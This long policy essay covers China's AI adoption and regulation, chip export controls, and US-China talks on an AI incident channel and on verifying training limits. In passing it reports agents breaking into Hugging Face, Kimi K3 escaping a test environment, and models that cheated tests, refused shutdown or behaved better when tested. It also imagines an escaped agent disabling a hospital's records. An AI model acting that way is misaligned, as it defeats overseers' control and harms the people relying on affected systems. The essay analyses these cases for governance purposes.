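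Wider adoption of AI could matter more than having the best model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best American model raises productivity by 10 per cent in the businesses that use it, and a slightly older Chinese model raises it by 8 per cent. If businesses that produce a fifth of American output use the first model, American productivity rises by 2 per cent. If businesses that produce half of Chinese output use the second, Chinese productivity rises by 4 per cent.

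AI Plus fits Ding's theory well because its targets concern use rather than invention. Use is growing. AI has spread quickly through leading hospitals and among pupils, and IDC forecasts that Chinese customers will buy about 20 times as many tokens from cloud companies in 2026 as in 2025.

Wider use of AI does not always help, as the fall in pupils' exam scores shows. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so foreigners who looked mainly at its inventions overestimated its power. Cheap open models remove one obstacle to wider use, but a small factory still needs someone who can connect a model to its machines and records.

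An organization that uses AI needs chips, either its own or a cloud company's. Forecasting wind or checking a scan for cancer takes little computing power, so a chip shortage should not hold back these uses much. A personal tutor for every pupil or agents that work all day for millions of businesses would need far more. Some Chinese cloud companies have already raised prices during chip shortages, and higher prices discourage the small clinics and schools that AI Plus is supposed to reach.

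Huawei's chips may be better suited to running AI models than to training them. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming Huawei charges about $20,000. But the two chips may offer the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model writes answers. Huawei can't currently make enough chips, but if it could, China could run its existing models cheaply even while it struggled to train better ones.

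A chip shortage could also slow some dangers, such as large-scale hacking by AI agents or censorship of every private conversation. But the Chinese government can decide who gets the chips. If it puts the police and the armed forces first, export controls could deprive hospitals and schools of AI while doing little to limit surveillance or weapons. Foreign governments could reduce this problem by allowing sales of chips for uses such as medicine, but they would have trouble checking where the chips went.

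Ding's theory may fit AI less well if AI soon does most of the work of improving itself. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, partly because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new skills. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work, so the country with the best model might also spread it fastest. Anthropic expects something like this by 2028, which is why it puts so much weight on the lead. If people still have to adapt AI to each workplace, a lead of a year or two will matter less, and restricting chips for everyday use will harm ordinary people more than it improves safety.

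## China's own rules on AI risk

China has no single AI law. A company that launches a chatbot or an agent there faces regulations and technical standards from several ministries, some binding and some advisory. Most of what China has written about loss of control over AI is advisory.

### Launching a chatbot

China's main rules for chatbots offered to the public are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. If a chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must register it and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues explain that the company has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

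A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into specific tests. It covers 31 kinds of risk and follows a model from its training data to monitoring after release. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies can ignore. But such a standard becomes binding in practice once a government regulation refers to it, as ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026) explains.

Regulators have paid particular attention to how models answer political questions. The Carnegie Endowment reports that teams from the Cyberspace Administration checked how often models gave acceptable answers on politically sensitive topics. Even so, the agency's register of generative AI services grew by 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Carnegie suggests that officials may have come to see chatbots as less of a threat than social media, because a chatbot's wrong answer about Taiwan reaches one person,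 while a post can reach millions.

Since September 2025 the company has also had to label what its chatbot produces, with a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file. The Interim Measures require the company to stop any illegal output it discovers, correct the model and report the problem. Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. In serious cases they can suspend the service.

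### Rules for agents

An AI agent can do harm without producing any illegal content. Mondaq's legal analysis *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but has permission to issue refunds, and starts issuing them.

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies published a policy on AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and said that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes these as requirements, but Mondaq's lawyers classify the document as a policy that shows where regulation is heading. If an agent hands out refunds by mistake or leaks customers' data, its owner's liability comes from existing laws and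 contracts.

In July 2026 China's standards authority approved a plan to write a binding standard for AI agents that serve the public, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The standard is to cover leaks of information, excessive permissions, misuse of tools and behaviour the user did not intend. Regulators could use it to decide which agents may enter the market. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that also sells cloud services, is one of the three lead drafters. The government does not appear to have published a draft by early December.

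China has moved faster on rules for devices. In November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with built-in agents. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026) reports that these devices must pass compatibility tests before they can connect to the network. To update an agent, a company must send the ministry a plan stating how many users will receive the update and how the company will protect their data. Afterwards it must submit a report, and experts must assess the update before it becomes a regular service. In effect, the notice requires companies to release updates in stages, though only for agents built into devices.

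Officials also want to be able to trace AI agents. In July they issued identity codes to more than 2,000 agents under guidance standards, as etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準應用推進* (2026) reports, and the market regulator plans to make the codes mandatory eventually. On 4 November Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organisations published a voluntary pact on agents. It calls for a circuit breaker that stops agents that behave abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

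| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding for services offered to the public |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | Recommended |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Binding |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Advice |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance |
| Safety standard for agents | Plan approved July 2026 | Binding once adopted |
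| Notice on devices with agents | November 2026 | Binding for new devices and updates |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advice |

### How loss of control entered official policy

The last document in the table brought the risk of losing control of AI into Chinese policy. The first version of the framework, from September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times reports that the second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle of "preventing loss of control". That version also warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

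China's leaders have started to treat AI accidents as possible emergencies. In February 2025, the new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring. That April, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. In July 2026, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

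The standards committee published a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, says the new version treats agents and robots as separate sources of risk. Under the framework, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When an agent is retired, its operator should cancel its credentials and shut down anything it has left running. The framework also discusses models that cheated in tests or refused to shut down.

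"Loss of control" can mean very different things in these documents. In the 2024 framework, it includes an AI competing with humanity for power. In the May 2026 policy, "operational loss of control" appears beside data poisoning and software flaws, and seems to mean something closer to an agent deleting the wrong files. Limiting an agent's permissions is a good way to prevent the second problem, but a much more capable AI might get around the limits. Xi did not specify in his statement which he meant.

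The government also worries about AI risks other than loss of control, and may worry about some of them more. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* shows that threats to political security came first, followed by cyberattacks and leaks of secrets. None of the six was AI escaping human control. The third framework also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can interrupt the supply of technology.

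### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some of the Chinese experts who worry most about catastrophic risks belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to bodies such as Britain's AISI. Its Chinese name translates roughly as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which puts development before safety and more accurately describes the group as a network.

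*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the association links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. Its best-known experts are Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computer science; Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

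The association's main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. In mid-2025 it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Singer and colleagues find its claim of government support credible, but they could not establish its exact relationship with the state. They think Beijing backs the association largely because China wants a place in international discussions. The association cannot demand a test or delay a release, so it depends on its members' influence. That influence may be considerable, since academics at Tsinghua often advise the leadership, and Singer and colleagues think the group may have affected how Xi talks about AI risk.

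### Planning for an AI emergency

China has a well-established system for handling disasters, which its Emergency Response Law divides into four phases. Zhang and colleagues want to use this system to make developers adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The proposal focuses on catastrophes that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

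In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, a developer might decide to restrict access to any model that gives an amateur serious help with making a biological weapon. In the second, monitoring and early warning, it tests its models regularly and watches for suspicious requests from users. If something goes wrong, it moves to response and rescue, suspending the model and informing the authorities. Cloud companies could also cut off computing power to an AI that was copying itself. The last phase, recovery and reconstruction, consists of finding out what failed and rehearsing for the next emergency.

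The standards committee already uses the four phases in its emergency guidelines for generative AI, so the proposal would not need a new bureaucracy. Those guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They are voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks.

The third phase would work badly for open-weight models. A developer can't suspend copies that people have already downloaded, so it would have to find any dangerous ability before release. The fourth phase depends on companies being honest about their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that do not assign blame, but a company that fears losing permission to operate still has a reason to hide what went wrong. China could copy a principle from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which reporting an incident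 is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### How confidence affects the rules

Whether Beijing adopts such a proposal may depend on how secure its leaders feel. Carnegie describes a cycle, with four periods since 2017, in which leaders loosen control when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The economy also matters, because strict rules are easier to accept when it is growing.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
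|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Large fines and rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Milder rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Strong after DeepSeek's success | Weak | Unclear |

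The government softened the Interim Measures when the economy was struggling and ChatGPT was far ahead. The first draft had required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. In the same period, the government put off plans for a comprehensive AI law, which the State Council had announced in 2023, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023).

Carnegie's first period fits the theory less well. Carnegie says economic growth and leaders' confidence in Chinese AI favored the same policy until 2025, but in 2017 the economy was growing steadily while leaders thought Chinese AI was behind. They chose to promote AI, which suggests confidence matters more than growth. Four periods are too few to be sure, especially since the pandemic and Xi's wider campaign against large technology companies also affected policy.

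The theory predicts that China will loosen its rules if it falls further behind and tighten them if it catches up, especially if its economy recovers. Looser rules could be dangerous, because developers who are losing a race may also be more willing to skip precautions. When China has tightened control in the past, it has mostly targeted information and companies. A more confident government might therefore censor chatbots more strictly and still not test them for dangerous abilities.

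The pattern also explains content rules better than policy on loss of control. China's first AI safety framework appeared in September 2024, when Beijing was loosening its rules to help developers catch up. Contact with foreign scientists and governments seems to explain the framework better, since Chinese officials had attended Britain's AI Safety Summit the year before.

China's recent announcements combine plans for tighter rules with continued support for AI development. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which is consistent with the government believing it has technology worth protecting. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster legislation and safety standards for every stage of a model's life cycle. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports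 that he also wants companies to disclose safety incidents and security flaws. But he offered them transition periods and supervised trials, and said China would continue to encourage open models.

A comprehensive AI law still seems some way off. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August that the country was speeding up research into one. The national legislature's standing committee ended its session on 6 November by passing laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On AI, it ratified an agreement that sets up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Individual standards are moving faster. On 2 December the industry ministry proposed mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including limits on encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on the robots.

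### What the rules miss

China's newer tests, like its binding rules, mostly check a model's output rather than how dangerous its abilities are. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a test platform that the industry ministry began building in July. Its six categories are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. A model could do well in all six and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

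When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested coding models, one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs professionals to regularly test models' safeguards and check their training data and open-source components for hidden flaws.

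The Interim Measures also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If a Chinese company's agents did the same, the company could face penalties under laws against hacking, but the Measures would not have required anyone to check the agents first.

China's rules partly cover open-weight models. A company that offers one to the Chinese public as a chatbot has to register the service, but someone who runs a copy at home does not. This matters because some open models are now very capable. According to The Straits Times, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a closed environment in August 2026 while AISI was testing it.

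The proposed export controls could give the government more power over such models. They would restrict the export of core technology, including parameters, for models that are trained on sensitive data and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could get licences automatically. Officials would learn what a company was releasing when it got an automatic licence, but the licence would not prevent a dangerous release.

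Enforcement could also suffer because the government has conflicting interests in AI. Zhang and colleagues cite a legal scholar who points out that the state makes policy, invests in AI companies, buys their products and also regulates them. The conflict is especially strong in provinces and cities, because officials who have promised Beijing a large local AI industry have little reason to report that their best local company broke the rules.

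Local governments and technology companies in China quickly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in early 2026. China's cyber emergency centre then warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Beijing could overrule local governments, but it acted only after the agent was in wide use. A national body that tested new agents before local governments bought them could find such problems earlier.

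### Binding rules and voluntary promises

Defenders of China's system can point out that its government can keep a chatbot off the market, while American developers have mostly made promises they can withdraw. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues use this case to argue that China should write safety policies into law. Chinese companies are also used to security assessments before release, so if the government decided to add tests for dangerous abilities, it would already have a procedure for them.

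This argument is strong on the government's power but weaker on catastrophic risk, because China's binding rules barely cover biological weapons or loss of control, and the documents that do are only advisory. Chinese developers can therefore ignore the guidance that matters most for preventing a catastrophe, just as American developers can abandon their promises.

American rules are no longer entirely voluntary either. Under California's law, large developers must follow the safety plans they publish, and report incidents within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires government approval before a release, and the maximum fine is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat offences in New York. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay either fine, but would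 find it harder to accept having its service suspended, as can happen to a company in China.

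## Agreements between Beijing and Washington

Neither country's rules can protect its hospitals from an AI agent that a company in the other country has failed to contain. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. Biden and Xi promised six months later to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

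Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to plans for new talks. When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own account. The table compares the White House's fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

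| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House says both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text still refers to AI. Researchers such as Rendall and colleagues use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than any existing system. By that definition, no AI today could cause an "SI incident". Officials presumably won't use the word that way, but neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026),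 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what the two sides would tell each other.

Beijing and Washington also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the Chinese text appeared, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua reported.

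### What happened in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the September summit, described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him as saying that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, also quotes the remark about testing. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

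Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the second would let a drone choose its own target in a small operation. Both go further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons.

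China's account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit. It was also unclear whether officials had held a separate round of the dialogue or opened the channel.

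### How an incident channel could work

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel between them.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agent escapes from the test and uses a stolen password to enter a hospital network in Chengdu. It damages a database there, so doctors can't open patient records and the hospital cancels surgeries. The hospital's technicians can see only that someone on an American server has broken in.

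The company notices the traffic, stops the agent and reports the incident to the US government. Officials decide that it passes the threshold and send an alert to Beijing. The alert includes the password and network addresses the agent used, when it got in, and when the company stopped it. The hospital can then change the password and restore its records from a backup. Chinese officials can look for the same agent in other hospitals and tell the armed forces that this does not appear to be the start of an attack. Meanwhile, the company looks for copies of the agent still running and keeps its logs as evidence.

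How soon the Americans would send the alert depends on the threshold. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other online resource would be a likely trigger, in which case they would send it as soon as they knew about the break-in. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Under that threshold, the Americans might wait until the hospital had cancelled operations.

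A low threshold gives earlier warnings but many more of them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report for the World Internet Conference counts more than 7,900 AI incidents worldwide in 2024, or over 20 a day. Most would not concern both countries, but staff who receive many trivial alerts may overlook a serious one.

### Where the channel could fail

The company might not report the break-in, because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity. California requires large developers to report some dangerous incidents, but not necessarily to the officials in Washington who would run the channel. A similar accident in a Chinese laboratory might also go unreported, because China's rules on generative AI don't cover internal use.

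Poor reporting would also make silence harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 such break-ins are deliberate attacks and 80 are accidents. The attacker's government sends a false alert claiming an accident in 6 of the attacks and stays silent in the other 14. If governments report 90 per cent of accidents, they stay silent about 8. Attacks then make up 14 of the 22 break-ins without an alert, or 64 per cent.

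| Share of accidents reported | Chance of an attack after an alert | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 64% |
| 50% | 13% | 26% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |

If governments report only 30 per cent of accidents through the channel, neither side can use it to tell whether a break-in was deliberate. It could be more dangerous if Beijing wrongly believed that Washington reported nearly every accident. Chinese officials would then think an unreported break-in was likely to be an attack, even if a company had simply failed to report its mistake.

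Beijing might not believe an alert saying that an intrusion was accidental. In AFP's report, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The alert could include information that an attacker would want to keep to itself, such as the stolen passwords and any hidden way back into the network. Sharing these would end the sender's access, making its claim of an accident more believable.

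Secrecy makes this harder. If the agent belonged to an intelligence agency, a full alert would reveal how the agency breaks into networks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the developer might not know about it, and Beijing would have nothing to report. The two governments need to decide whether the developer's country, the country where the model runs or the user's country should be responsible for an incident.

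Finally, one side may not answer the other's call. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff might work better, because they could exchange network addresses without their leaders having to appear friendly. But a warning about nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA.

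### What more the two countries could agree

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, proposes shared terms for AI risks and responses graded by severity. Shared terms would help because even within China, documents use "loss of control" for very different dangers. Technical staff could handle a minor break-in, while damage to a hospital might require a call between senior officials within hours.

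His colleague Li Yan, writing in HK01, suggests early warnings of risks, notification of incidents and red lines for dangerous behaviour. Li describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither country wants to stop alone and louder calls to slow down make everyone go faster. Notifying each other of incidents doesn't solve that problem, because both countries can keep racing.

Chris McGuire, who also studied Huawei's chip production, thinks the September result may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks and build some trust. The Shenzhen meeting mostly supports his view, since it added a statement on military AI but, as far as public accounts show, no definitions or inspections.

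*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries limit their talks for now to exchanging technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, without negotiating over export controls or open models. It also recommends that technical experts join senior officials in the talks, because the Geneva talks stalled. Such an exchange could start quickly, but it would leave out the disputes that most affect how fast each country develops AI.

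### Checking that both sides keep their promises

If Beijing and Washington promised to report AI accidents, some violations would be discovered without formal checks, because the victim often notices the damage. But if they promised to limit the training of new models, each would want proof that the other was complying, because a country that kept the promise could fall behind one that cheated.

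Suppose the two countries agreed to declare any training run that used more than 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, a limit chosen here for illustration. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that capacity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would then reach the limit in about 145 days. It would need around 140 megawatts of electricity, so satellites could probably spot the building, its cooling equipment and its power supply.

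Accounting for every chip would be harder. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by enough to equip 13 such data centres. A developer could also split the training among smaller sites that look like ordinary data centres, though the training would probably take longer.

Satellites also can't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre were doing undeclared work, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least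 one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The method works only on chips that inspectors know about and can reach. Inspectors would also need equipment that both countries trusted, and a way to rerun training without learning the developer's secrets. With present methods, they could therefore roughly count very large data centres, but could not reliably enforce a limit on training. Better training methods would weaken even a well-enforced limit by letting developers do more with less computation.

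Promises about safety testing are easier to check for open models. American evaluators can download an open Chinese model after its release and test it themselves, as CAISI has done. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with a closed American model unless the company cooperates. Even when evaluators have access, a model might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each country needs institutions that can evaluate models, define risk thresholds and speak for their government. It expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several small arrangements instead of one treaty. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says arms control is an imperfect guide for AI because arms-control talks mostly dealt with threats between states, while AI could also help terrorists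 or act against its own makers. Another difference is that competing private companies build AI in the United States.

### A world organisation and scientists' talks

China has also promoted wider cooperation. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and its legislature ratified the founding agreement in November. Li also mentions a planned fund to help developing countries build their own AI skills, and a Chinese-backed UN resolution with a similar aim. These plans could give poorer countries more say and more help. But they would do little to restrain the two countries with the most capable models unless both took part, and Washington rejects global governance of AI.

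In September a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the new channel's narrow focus on safety and warnings meant that Beijing was moving towards the American approach. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, the spokesman answered by repeating China's support for the UN. Beijing seems to want both the channel and a role for the UN. These aims need not conflict, since two governments can warn each other about accidents while they disagree about who should write global AI rules.

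Scientists began meeting before their governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in 2023, bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines, including that AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself.

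Six months later, China's first AI safety framework warned about AI that copies itself. The scientists may have influenced it, but the same ideas were already common in research papers and at Britain's AI summit. The red lines are not binding on any developer.

Experts may also have influenced the official talks. In October 2025, experts from both countries agreed that AI poses risks no single country can manage, in a consensus paper published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). Bessent later chose the same committee for his speech, so its members have access to officials. Concordia AI's newsletter reports that Zhao Hai, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January 2026 for the official talks to be revived, and that the former diplomat Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. The governments announced new talks in May.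 This doesn't prove that the experts changed policy, because more capable models and a series of accidents had given both governments their own reasons to talk.

### Does an American lead help?

A confident government can more easily cooperate, which supports Anthropic's preference for building a lead before negotiating. Chan told AFP that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. McGuire's view also implies that Beijing might compromise more readily if it had no hope of catching up.

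The country leading in AI has more to worry about when its rival's models become equally dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that Chinese models would probably soon match the hacking abilities of the best American ones, and that misuse of either could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. When the two countries' models are about equally capable, each country needs the other to be careful and has something to offer in return.

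In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Triolo objects that Anthropic doesn't explain how safety talks would survive tougher efforts to hold China back. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Washington consider loosening its chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. This might win Chinese cooperation, but it would shorten the U.S. lead that Anthropic wants Washington to bargain with.

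The Cold War offers some evidence for both views. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and both sides could count each other's launchers by satellite.

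These three cases suggest that a warning channel can work whether or not one country is far ahead, although three is a small sample and nuclear weapons are much easier to count than AI models. A less advanced AI agent can still shut down a hospital, so both countries gain from hearing about accidents. Limits on training are more likely when the two countries are close to equal, because a country that is far behind would suspect that the limits were meant to keep it there.
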